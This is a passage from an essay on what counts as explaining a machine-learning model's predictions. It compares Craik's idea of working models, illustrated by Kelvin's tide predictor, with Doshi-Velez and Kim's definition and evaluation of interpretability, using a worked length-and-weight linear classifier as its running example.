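# Quasi-explanations and deep explanations: what Craik, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and their critics count as explaining a model

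## Models, attributes and the question of what explains a prediction

A predictive model takes measurements of a case and returns a prediction about it. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient has a disease. In machine learning, a computer program builds the model from past cases with known outcomes, and developers then check its accuracy on other cases. A model can pass this check even if nobody can say why it makes the predictions it does. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI (XAI), try to explain these predictions. They present models to people in many ways, including formulas, rules, rankings of measurements and highlighted images, and they disagree about which of these explain anything.

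### A linear model with two attributes

An attribute is one measured property of a case, such as a patient's temperature or an applicant's income. Statisticians and programmers also call it a feature or a variable. A linear model multiplies each attribute by a fixed number, adds the products and predicts from the total. The fixed number is the attribute's weight, and the list of all the weights is the weight vector. The philosopher of science Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, writes the general form as

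f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where the X's are the attributes, the w's are their weights and β is a constant, the intercept. Training consists of finding values for β and the weights that bring the output close to the known outcomes.

Suppose that a model sorts objects into two classes using their length in decimetres (tenths of a metre) and their weight in kilograms. It puts an object in class 1 if

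0.2 × length + weight in kilograms > 9

and in class 2 otherwise. An object 30 decimetres long that weighs 4 kilograms scores 6 + 4 = 10, so it goes into class 1. The word "weight" has two senses here. The object's weight in kilograms is an attribute, while the weights in the technical sense are the multipliers, 0.2 for length and 1 for kilograms. When a linear model predicts a quantity, such as a price, the total itself is the prediction and the method is linear regression. Comparing the total with a cut-off, as in this example, makes it linear discrimination.

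Räz identifies several properties that make linear models easy to grasp, and the example has all of them. The model is easy to picture, since a straight line separates the two classes on a chart of length against mass. Each weight corresponds directly to how the output behaves. The contributions of the attributes add up, and the same change in an attribute has the same effect everywhere, so one more decimetre raises the score by 0.2 whatever the object's length or mass. A surplus in one attribute can therefore make up for a shortage in the other, at a rate of five decimetres to the kilogram. An object 50 decimetres long that weighs only half a kilogram scores 10.5 and falls in class 1.

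A short logical rule works differently from a linear model. One such rule is "if the length is at least 30 decimetres and the weight is at least 4 kilograms, then the object is in class 1". The 30-decimetre, 4-kilogram object meets both conditions. The 50-decimetre object fails the weight condition, and extra length cannot make up for that. The rule therefore covers only some of the objects that the linear model assigns to class 1, and covering the rest would take more rules. However, applying the rule doesn't require adding decimetres to kilograms. A decision tree arranges such conditions in branches, so that each case follows one path of yes-or-no answers to a prediction.

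A neural network could do the same sorting from the same two attributes. It computes many weighted sums, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative total with zero) and feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums, often repeating this over many layers. Because of the nonlinear steps, the effect of one more decimetre depends on how long and how heavy the object already is, and no single number in the network gives that effect. Large networks have billions of weights, and a person who read them all would learn little about why the network made a prediction.

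### Black boxes and glass boxes

Writers call models of the last kind black boxes, and contrast them with glass boxes or white boxes. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) uses "glass box" for a model that either contains an explanation of how it predicts or allows someone to add one quite directly. It gives decision trees and logical rules as examples, and its black boxes include random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and the convolutional neural networks common in image recognition.

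A model may be a black box for reasons other than complexity. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the term to proprietary functions as well as to those too complicated for any human to comprehend. If a company kept the length-and-weight formula secret, even that formula would be a black box to its customers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes opacity relative to the person. A model may be opaque to its developers if they cannot follow the computation, to experts in the field of application if they can see no scientific sense in it, or to lay users if they can make no everyday sense of it. A formula that a programmer reads at a glance may still be opaque to a physician. This matters particularly for linear models, because their reputation as glass boxes comes largely from people who are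 comfortable with formulas.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues hold that a glass box can be both accurate and interpretable. Citing Rudin among others, they reject the popular view that black boxes predict better and that users must give up accuracy to get interpretability.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Why did the model put this object in class 1?" and "Why does this object belong in class 1?" sound alike, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. The model put the object in class 1 because the score was 10 and the cut-off is 9, and this answer is complete because nothing else went into the output. The answer to the second question depends on what class 1 is. If it stood for crates that break in transit, a good answer would describe how the strain on a crate grows with its length and load. The sum 6 + 4 doesn't describe that relationship, even if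 the model has never made a mistake.

The two questions are especially easy to confuse in lending. Counterfactual explanations, which are common there, describe a change that would have led to a rejected applicant's acceptance, such as a higher income. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that writers often present these as explanations of the world as well as the model. The relation between the application and the loan decision is correct by definition, since the model produces the decision, but the model's relations need not capture what causes a borrower to default.

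Afroogh and colleagues make a similar point about LIME, a tool that approximates a complex model around a single prediction with a simpler one. If LIME marks "age" as important in a loan decision, age may really affect creditworthiness, it may stand in for some other variable, or the model may reflect historical bias in the data. LIME's output cannot show which of these is true. They conclude that XAI, by default, "explains" the model but not the world. They are writing about after-the-fact explanations of complex systems, but a large weight on age in a linear lending model would leave the same possibilities open.

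*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfect description of a perfect predictor is not as good as a description of the thing predicted. Oh and Jin distinguish reliability, the match between a model's predictions and actual outcomes, from faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. Neither check involves the causes or mechanisms behind the outcomes, so neither can show that the model arrives at its answers in the way that nature does. A model may track a phenomenon closely through correlations that have no part in producing it. To get from the model to the mechanism, a scientist also needs something like established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin concede that a reliable model justifies belief in its predictions, and that a faithful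 account of it can, with outside support, suggest hypotheses worth testing.

Their argument concerns opaque models, but its reasoning also applies to the linear model, where it helps isolate the difficulty. The explanation of a purely linear model is necessarily faithful because it is the same formula that computes the output, so any remaining doubt is about how well that formula describes the world.

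The qualification "purely" is needed, though, because weights can be an incomplete account even of the model itself if the model also contains something else. *findr* (2026) presents a credit-risk model that joins a linear part to a neural network, which supplies whatever the linear part misses. On the MyHome data set, where the underlying relation is approximately linear, the weights came close to fully explaining the decisions. On the Taiwan and GMSC data sets they did not, although they could still be read.

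### What counts as answering "why"

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) introduces explanation as the answer to a why-question. On their account, now known as the covering-law view, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions include the glass tube, the mercury inside it and the hot water. The laws concern how the two materials expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass. The drop and the rise follow logically from a proper statement of these laws and conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim also require that the statements be true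 and that the deduction need the laws. For them, an explanation has the same logical form as a prediction, and the two differ only in whether the event is already known.

That last claim would help defenders of predictive models, but it attracted a standard objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* illustrates it with a barometer. If a storm approaches whenever the barometer falls rapidly, we can deduce from a rapid fall that a storm is approaching, but the fall does not explain the storm. On the rival causal view, explaining an event means identifying its cause, so a deduction from a mere symptom explains nothing. Michael Scriven, an early advocate of this view, gave the example of a person whose knee catches a table and tips a bottle of ink onto the carpet. That person can explain the stain completely without citing any law.

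The covering-law and causal views agree about what explains the small linear model's output, but differ about what explains the object's actual class. The formula and the two measurements entail that the model will return class 1, and they also describe the steps by which the computer got there. To explain why the object really belongs to class 1, the covering-law view would require a genuine law about such objects, and the model may offer only a pattern found in a sample. The causal view would also require that length and heaviness cause the object to belong to class 1. Fitting a model for accuracy does not ensure this, because an attribute that is correlated with the class without causing it, like the barometer, can improve predictions as much as a cause can.

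### The parties to the dispute

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist and philosopher Kenneth Craik (1943) asked how thought manages to predict events, and concluded that it uses models that work as the world works. The machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) wrote *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* when work on interpretability was multiplying without an agreed definition or test. They observed that a researcher might declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, and then optimise within that class. Kovalerchuk and his co-authors, who are computer scientists, cite both works and set a stricter condition. They require an explanation to make sense in the domain, meaning the field of work in which people use the model, and call an explanation that relies on terms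 foreign to the domain only a "quasi-explanation".

That condition conflicts most directly with common opinion about linear models. Molnar's widely used textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduces linear regression as one of the simple, interpretable models. *NIMO* (2025), which extends linear models with a neural network, describes their coefficients (another word for weights) as "inherently interpretable feature effects". *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) traces this reputation mainly to the apparent one-to-one correspondence between attributes and weights. Each attribute has its own weight, which seems to show how much the attribute matters, so on this view the weights are already the explanation.

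Kovalerchuk and colleagues call this incorrect as a general statement. They argue that the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature means nothing to a doctor, so the weights in that sum mean nothing either. The relative sizes of the weights can also change with the units of measurement. The statistician Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, has a milder complaint. He doubts that a regression formula makes it easy to see which terms have the largest effect, or why the prediction for one case is unusually high or low. The example supports him, since length looks like the minor attribute, with a weight of 0.2 against 1, yet it supplied six of the object's ten points. Rousseeuw proposes a better display of the same formula, which would satisfy someone who wants to see how the model reached its output. It would not satisfy Kovalerchuk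 and colleagues, because the sum would still have no meaning in a doctor's or a lender's work.

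## Craik's account: to explain is to have a working model

Kenneth Craik wrote *The Nature of Explanation* just before digital computers came into use, so the calculating machines in it run on gears and pulleys. He opens the book by asking what we mean by "explaining" anything, and begins his answer with what an explanation lets a person do. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, quotes him as saying that someone who can explain a phenomenon can predict and use it better than other people can. Craik calls an explanation "a kind of distance-receptor in time". Eyes and ears are distance receptors because they let an animal detect things it hasn't yet touched, and an explanation similarly lets a person anticipate things that haven't yet happened.

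Hempel and Oppenheim, writing five years later, gave explanation and prediction the same logical form. Craik's opening claim is the weaker one that whoever can explain can predict. This is consistent with someone using a barometer to predict the weather without being able to explain it.

### Five attitudes to explanation

Craik reviews five attitudes to explanation before he states his own theory. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, lists them as a priori, sceptical, descriptive, relational and causal.

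People with the a priori attitude start from principles they take to be certain before any experience. Craik replies that they can only assert these principles dogmatically, because every attempt to justify them fails when followed through. Complete sceptics, who doubt that we can know anything of the world, need words to state their doubt. Words are useful only because symbols do stand for things, so a consistent sceptic would have to keep silent. Podnieks reports that Craik thinks we discover the external world and don't need to prove it. We put forward hypotheses in words or other symbols and check them against experience. One kind of symbolism may fail in a particular case, as Euclidean geometry apparently does for the space between the stars, but if every kind always failed, we could not even recognise objects.

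Descriptive and relational theories do not identify causes, and Craik's main example is quantum mechanics. He accepted that it predicted phenomena well, but objected when physicists concluded that nature itself is indeterministic. He thought they were mistaking the limits of their instruments for a feature of reality, and he expected someone to find a causal mechanism behind the probabilities. Podnieks calls these arguments naive, though he notes that Einstein was on the same side. Later experiments are strong evidence against the kind of local mechanism that Craik seems to have hoped for.

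Craik preferred the causal attitude. Williams describes it as the view of "the man in the street", for whom explaining means "giving the causes of things and saying why they happen". Craik argued that our words and concepts are too full of causation for any formal analysis to remove it, and that Newton, Maxwell, Rutherford and Darwin made their discoveries by tracing causes, but he did not claim to prove that causes exist. He admitted that nobody can trace causes completely. He advised trying out the idea of causation for as long as it works, and if it failed for electrons, it would still work just as well for bridges and tides.

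### Three steps and a shared structure

In chapter 5 Craik takes the external world and causation for granted and divides the prediction of an event into three steps. An engineer planning a bridge first translates it into symbols, such as numbers for its span and load. The engineer then reasons from these symbols to others, such as a number for the greatest strain. Finally, the engineer translates the result back, by building to the design or by recognising that a real bridge has behaved as predicted. The result is similar to what the engineer would have found by building a bridge haphazardly and measuring its strength, although there is no physical bridge in the engineer's mind.

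Some machines go through the same steps. Craik mentions the anti-aircraft predictor, which worked out where to aim at a moving aircraft, and Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. In these devices the positions of gears take the place of words and numbers.

The linear model that sorts objects by length and weight also goes through these three steps. Somebody measures an object and enters 30 and 4, the computer calculates 10, and somebody reads the 10 as "class 1". Any predictive program fits the three steps, so they cannot distinguish an explanation from a formula that merely predicts correctly. Craik's definition of a model adds a stronger condition, that the model must be a physical or chemical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. He means only that the model "works in the same way as the process it parallels" in whatever aspects are under consideration.

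Williams explains that a model in this sense resembles its original in how its parts are related, but may differ in properties such as colour and size. His example is the differential analyser, a machine of wheels and discs that Craik also mentions. Its operators could connect its parts so that the same equations governed the machine and the system they wanted to study. Craik also finds such parallels in nature, for instance between the emptying of a pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur. People build models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the original. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a small ship in a tank.

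### The tide predictor

Kelvin's machine is Craik's best example. He says that its pulleys and levers look nothing like a tide, but that the machine combines oscillations of various frequencies into one oscillation that closely matches the changing level of the sea. He gives no formula. The usual one is

h(t) = A₁ cos(ω₁t + p₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + p₂) + …

or, for short, h(t) = Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + pᵢ). Here h(t) is the height of the water above its average level at time t. Each term is a regular rise and fall. Its amplitude A is how far it rises above the average, its frequency ω is how fast it repeats, and its phase p fixes where in its cycle it stands when the clock starts. In the machine, each term has its own pulley, which gears move up and down at the right rate. One long wire passes round all the pulleys, so the free end of the wire moves by the total.

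The two largest terms at many harbours come from the moon and the sun. The main lunar term repeats about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the main solar term every 12 hours. Suppose the lunar amplitude at a harbour is 2 metres and the solar amplitude is 0.7 metres. When the two crests coincide, high water is 2.7 metres above the average. The solar term gains about 25 minutes on the lunar term in each cycle, so after about a week its trough falls on the lunar crest and high water reaches only 1.3 metres. A week later the crests coincide again. Sailors call the larger tides spring tides and the smaller ones neap tides, and anyone who understands the two terms can see why these tides alternate.

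The numbers in the formula come from two places. Astronomers supply the frequencies, which follow from the motions of the earth, moon and sun and are the same for every harbour. The amplitudes and phases depend on the shape of the coast and the sea bed, and tidal analysts usually find them by fitting the formula to past records from the harbour in question. That makes the tide predictor a closer relative of machine learning than its pulleys suggest. In fact, once the frequencies are known, the formula is a linear model in the exact sense. By a standard identity,

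A cos(ωt + p) = a cos(ωt) + b sin(ωt), where a = A cos p and b = −A sin p.

The attributes are cos(ωt) and sin(ωt), which anyone can calculate from the time, and their weights are a and b. Craik's own example of a working model is therefore a weighted sum with weights fitted to data, so anyone who accepts his account can't reject weighted sums as such.

The tide predictor does have two advantages over the length-and-weight model. First, each of its main terms stands for a cause that astronomers knew about independently of the harbour's records. Second, every term is a height of water, and in the open sea the lunar and solar tides combine, very nearly, by adding their heights. The wire adds up the movements of the pulleys, so the machine combines the tides in nearly the same way as the sea does.

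### When addition mirrors something

Craik also asks why such parallels exist. He suggests that the objects around us are combinations of a few kinds of basic unit, such as electrons and protons, so processes that correspond to adding these units will occur in many places. If all pieces of pure iron consist of similar groupings of similar units, then the lengths of two pieces placed end to end will probably add according to some simple law, and so will the lengths of pieces of other substances. On this view, addition works for iron bars because of what they are made of and how they are placed.

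A little later, Craik asks why numbers can represent so many more processes than any other model can. He answers that physical combinations run into obstacles that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Someone who tries to extend the series of whole numbers by piling up bricks will find that the bricks fall over or run out. Craik gives "the difficulties of adding nine oranges to nine apples" as a subtler example of the same sort, along with the attempt to make a four-dimensional object. A machine that represented cubing by moving pointers along three axes would stop when the cube grew as large as the machine, whereas one that counted gear teeth could continue for as long as it had dials. The nervous system has a similar advantage, because it only has to produce patterns of excitation and never the objects themselves. Craik doesn't discuss statistics here, or which measurements a formula may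 add, so his oranges and apples are not an early warning against summing unlike attributes, such as a blood pressure and a temperature.

Craik's explanation of why numbers are so flexible has a consequence for formulas that he doesn't draw. Numbers can represent physically impossible processes as well as possible ones, provided they are consistent. So a sum can be correct on paper even if nothing in the world has combined. Showing that an addition mirrors something in the world requires a reason from outside arithmetic, such as the composition of iron or the behaviour of the sea.

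Craik adds that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. In the length-and-weight model, a score of 10 may belong to an object 30 decimetres long that weighs 4 kilograms, or to one 10 decimetres long that weighs 8. The tide predictor's total is also ambiguous, since many combinations of lunar and solar tide give a height of 1.5 metres. But that total stands for the level of the sea, which a gauge can measure whatever combination produced it. The score of 10 stands for no property of the object that anyone could identify, unless some theory of the two classes supplied one.

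### Prediction without explanation

Suppose a harbour clerk who has never heard that the moon affects the sea searches many years of tide records for the set of regular oscillations that fits them best. With enough records, the clerk could arrive at nearly the same frequencies, amplitudes and phases as the tidal analysts, and could order the same machine. The clerk would then predict the tide as well as anybody, but could not explain why high water has always come about fifty minutes later each day.

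Craik's definition doesn't distinguish the clerk's machine from the analysts', because the two machines are the same and have the same structure as the tide. The clerk can translate a time into pulley positions and the wire's final position back into a height of water. But the clerk can't translate the individual pulleys and doesn't know that one of them stands for the moon. If the analysts can explain the tide and the clerk cannot, having the right machine is not enough for an explanation.

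Williams, who writes about how animals represent the world, sees a related gap in Craik's reasoning. Craik goes rather quickly from the fact that animals anticipate events to the conclusion that they carry models in their heads. A dog that has often heard a bell before its meals will get ready to eat when the bell rings. In a sense it predicts the food, but Williams thinks it grossly misleading to say it has a small-scale model of the world, since its behaviour has merely become sensitive to a correlation. Behaviourist psychologists in Craik's day could explain this behaviour without mentioning models.

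Williams replies on Craik's behalf that Craik meant a more demanding kind of prediction. An engineer with a working model can say what would happen to a bridge that nobody has built, and Craik's main reason for thinking that nervous systems contain models is that they "permit trial of alternatives". Williams calls this ability "counterfactual competence". A system that has it can predict the results of untried actions because it models the causes at work. He also says that this reading captures only part of what Craik meant, which makes the stricter test partly Williams's own repair to the theory. Craik counted anti-aircraft predictors among his examples, and he later suggested that the brain uses prediction to make up for delays in its own signals.

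It is a good repair because it distinguishes the clerk from the analysts. If someone asks what the tides would be like without the moon, the analysts can disconnect the lunar pulleys and read off the small solar tide that remains. The clerk would not know which pulleys to disconnect. The test also shows the limits of the analysts' explanation, since their formula explains the timing of the tides much better than their size. They can't use the machine to predict how deepening a harbour channel would change the tides, because the effect of the coast and the sea bed is hidden in amplitudes and phases that they took from old records. For the same reason, they can't use it to explain why the tide rises ten metres at one port and only two at another.

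### Where the analogy breaks down

Craik acknowledges that any working model is a kind of analogy, and that every analogy is bound to break down somewhere. The model will have some properties the original lacks, or lack some the original has. For example, the tide predictor has no pulley to represent the weather, so a strong onshore wind can raise the sea well above the predicted height.

These failures are a problem mainly because it isn't clear which ones matter. Craik's definition covers only "the aspects under consideration at any moment", and he doesn't say who chooses them. Almost any model can qualify if the aspects are chosen generously enough. If the height of the water is the only aspect under consideration, a machine that produced the right heights by an absurd method would count as working in the same way as the sea. Podnieks notes that Craik knew of misleading, over-simplified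 models and of cases in which several models are possible, but this doesn't settle which aspects a model has to share.

Later writers made the model's user part of the definition. Podnieks quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who had read Craik and wrote in 1965 that one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions that interest them about the other. This definition makes the dependence on purpose explicit but drops the requirement that the two objects share a structure. If an observer only wanted to know when to sail, a printed tide table would be a model of the tide by Minsky's definition, but it would not be a working model by Craik's because a table doesn't carry out any process.

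Williams doesn't see the incompleteness of models as a problem. He points out that Craik wanted them to be cheap, quick and convenient, and later wrote that a model often differs from its original on purpose. A brain can keep an animal alive without a complete copy of the world. This is a good defence of models in the head, where survival decides which aspects count. But when one person explains something to another, they have to agree on which aspects count, and an explanation that satisfies a sailor may not satisfy the engineer who is deepening the channel.

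### Testing the hypothesis

Craik wanted experiments to decide whether his hypothesis that thought parallels reality was right, but he had no decisive one to offer. In chapter 5 he promises to consider only consequences that experimenters might be able to check, but admits he can't claim that these are critical tests. He describes the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology as scanty. At the end of the book he still hopes that readers will treat experiment as "the final arbiter". The hypothesis is hard to test because almost any successful piece of thinking would fit it. Craik expects a mistaken hypothesis to fail somewhere, but in chapter 5 he doesn't say what the failure would look like.

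The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later made Craik's idea more definite. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to this research, Craik believed that people reason by verbal rules, and cognitive scientists continued to assume that people follow the laws of logic until Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. In Johnson-Laird's theory, people reason by using the models themselves. Someone who hears that the cup is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the jug can picture the row and see that the cup is to the left of the jug, without applying a rule about "left of".

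Johnson-Laird (1985), in *Logical thinking*, summarised experiments suggesting that people represent what they hear or read on at least two levels. One stays close to the wording, and the other is a model of the situation described. To test a conclusion, people try to build another model in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If there is no such model, the conclusion is valid. This makes the idea easier to test, because an experimenter can choose premises that allow several models and see whether people who overlook one make the mistakes the theory predicts. But such experiments test a theory of reasoning, and even complete success would not show that having a model of something enables a person to explain it.

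### From having a model to giving an explanation

Johnson-Laird, who credits Craik with the underlying idea, holds that the core of understanding a thing is having a working model of it in the mind, much as a clock is a model of the earth's rotation. In his view, explaining the thing to someone else means giving them a blueprint for building such a model. The formula "to explain is to have a working model" fits his version better than Craik's, because Craik claimed only that paralleling events is a basic feature of thought and of explanation.

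His list of what understanding involves is longer than Craik's. It includes knowing what causes a phenomenon, what results from it, how to influence or prevent it, how to predict it and what its underlying structure is. Someone who knows these things understands the phenomenon "to some extent". The clerk knows one of these things but not most of the others, so on this account the clerk understands the tide a little, which seems right.

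A blueprint that satisfies one person may be grossly inadequate for another, because following any set of instructions takes knowledge and skill. The formula for the tide, for example, is a good blueprint for someone who knows what a cosine is and has heard of the moon's pull, but someone who knows neither could copy it out correctly and learn nothing from it about the sea. Still, Johnson-Laird says that people in most fields of expertise agree on what counts as a satisfactory explanation, because they share a body of knowledge and can state their criteria publicly.

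Machine learning researchers now cite Craik when they list criteria for interpretable models, sometimes as "Craik 1952", which is a reprint of his 1943 book. But he never defined interpretability for machines. He used machines as evidence about minds, reasoning that if pulleys can model the sea, nerve cells may be able to as well. He didn't ask whether a person looking at the pulleys would understand them. An explanation that a computer program gives to a doctor needs a reader. By contrast, Williams argues, one attraction of Craik's theory was that a model in the brain can guide behaviour without a little interpreter inside the head to read it.

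Anyone who applies Craik's account to a predictive program must therefore decide whether the reader needs a working model of the program or of what it predicts. Someone who learns the length-and-weight formula has a complete working model of the program. They can predict its output for any new object, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would test as forward simulation, and can say what would change if the programmers moved the cut-off from 9 to 11. But if class 1 stands for crates that break in transit, the same person may have no working model of breakage. A packer who has seen how a long crate sags under its load can guess what a thicker base would do, but the formula can't be used to predict this because it has no term for the base.

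## Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability in machine learning as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Most of the wording comes from Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret", which they cite. They turned the verb into an ability and added "to a human", so their definition, unlike Craik's, includes the person receiving the explanation.

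Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as an ability but don't specify whose. At one point they describe a system that explains its own reasoning, but they also allow for a model that people can read directly and for an account that somebody produces afterwards. They don't define "explain" either, and admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They mention Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation as deduction from laws, and other writers' accounts based on mechanisms, but don't choose between them. Instead, they propose to find out by experiment which explanations help people, and to use the results to define the word. Their one-sentence definition is therefore of little use by itself, and most of the substance is in their reasons for wanting explanations and their ways of testing them.

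### The argument from incompleteness

Developers usually train and check a model against a written goal, such as accuracy on past cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people often want things from a system that nobody can fully write down, so the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A high score then doesn't establish that the system does what they want. Explanations can reveal the gap between the written goal and what people want, so interpretability matters for these problems but not all problems.

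Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five kinds of case. Scientists want knowledge but can't completely state what knowledge is. Engineers want a car to be safe but can't list every situation in which it might fail. Lenders may find fairness too abstract to encode, or may protect some groups but overlook a bias that nobody had thought of. Designers may give a system a proxy for the real goal, such as controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two clear goals may compete, as privacy and accuracy sometimes do.

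Lipton (2016) started from a similar point a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The usual performance measures need only the predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. For example, a hiring program should find productive employees while being ethical and legal, but developers usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

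The claim is convincing for science and safety but less so for competing goals. If a hospital wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by protecting privacy, it can train the model with several levels of protection and plot the accuracy at each level. Explaining individual predictions would add little to the plot, and choosing a level of protection is a decision about values.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can calculate how unsure they are and allow for it. Suppose again that class 1 in the length-and-weight model stands for crates that break in transit, and that the scales are accurate to within 0.1 kilograms. A crate that scores 9.05 might actually score anything from 8.95 to 9.15, so its place in class 1 is doubtful, but the size of the doubt is known. The problem would be incompleteness if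 the people who recorded the breakages had counted a cracked slat and a ruined cargo alike, when the firm cares only about the cargo. Neither better scales nor more records of the same kind would reveal this.

But the boundary between the two can move. One of the paper's examples of an unforeseen bias is gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, and researchers could measure it once they had noticed it. Incompleteness therefore depends partly on what people have thought of so far.

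### Whether explanations reveal the gaps

The best-known case in favour concerns models that researchers trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One resulting rule, which Kim showed in a 2017 conference tutorial on the paper, gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Lipton explains that these patients had received more aggressive treatment, which lowered their risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, so learning it would have improved the model's accuracy on similar records. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had protected them.

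A doctor can tell from the rule that something has gone wrong, because the rule uses medical terms, doctors already know that asthma is dangerous, and the model actually follows the rule. Explanations of image classifiers haven't always met that last condition. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review the evidence on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues, including Kim, found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers reset all the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network. People find edges important, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network's decision.

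Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, ask why researchers hadn't noticed this earlier, and partly blame confirmation bias, since the maps showed "what we expected to see". In 2017 they had called explanations one way to "ensure" that the effects of gaps are visible. That now seems too strong, because a false explanation can reassure someone that there is no gap, even if they know the field well enough to spot the gap from a true one.

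### Systems that don't need explaining

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanation. In their view, a system can do without one if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it. Collision avoidance must qualify for the second reason, since its mistakes could kill people.

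The first reason is weaker, because developers may not foresee which mistakes will matter. In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Silva, Freitas and Handschuh suggest that users of image classifiers probably won't want explanations, but they also recall that in 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google responded by banning the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", and the ban was still in place almost three years later. Ad servers no longer look like a safe example either, since Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2021 article lists narrowly targeted news and advertising among the areas so new that the public hasn't agreed on what to allow.

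The argument also has a gap, because people may not need explanations wherever a goal is incomplete if they can find problems in other ways. The 2021 article describes several alternatives, including two that don't require anyone to understand the model. If people can quantify a goal, they can measure how well a system meets it before and after its release. This monitoring can detect small disparities across many loan decisions that a person inspecting the model might miss. Developers can also guarantee some properties by design, such as by building a credit model whose score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same.

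But someone has to decide in advance what to measure or guarantee. Monitoring a system by race, gender and age won't show that it is failing another group nobody thought of. Kim and Doshi-Velez therefore still value methods that can expose "unknown unknowns", flaws that people weren't looking for, and this part of the 2017 argument holds up best.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers had been judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

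Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task, or a shortened version of it, with the people who do that work. For the crate model, a firm might give some packers only the predictions, give others the formula as well, and count the crates that break. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also find out how much an explanation from another person helps. An experienced packer could explain the same predictions to a third group. If that group broke far fewer crates than the others, the formula would look poor even if it had helped a little. Such experiments provide strong evidence, but they are expensive and take up experts' time.

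Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real task. Lay people can take part, so studies cost less and can include more participants. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they are short of time.

Functionally grounded evaluation requires no experiments with people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and score models on it. A common proxy for linear models is the number of non-zero weights. The crate formula has two, so it scores better than a formula with ten, but the result means little unless experiments with people have already shown that having fewer weights helps. Proxies are also hard to compare across different kinds of model. The crate formula has two weights, the short rule has two conditions, and another program might justify its prediction by showing two similar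 past crates, but these explanations are not necessarily equally easy to understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. Anyone who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or on a closely related task, while a better score on a proxy supports only a claim about the proxy. Four years later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from mythos to diagnostics*, still found a "stark disconnect" between the narrow technical objectives researchers typically optimised for and the broad, often underspecified uses they claimed for their methods.

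### Three tasks for the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded experiments. In one, binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. Given the crate formula and the short rule "at least 30 decimetres and at least 4 kilograms", many people might pick the rule because it needs no arithmetic, and they could do so without noticing that it covers only some of the crates in class 1.

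In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and have to predict the model's output. For a crate 20 decimetres long that weighs 6 kilograms, someone with the formula can calculate 4 + 6 = 10 and correctly answer "class 1". Someone with only the short rule would probably answer "class 2", because the crate is less than 30 decimetres long. Whether the crate would really break doesn't matter, because the task is to predict the model's output.

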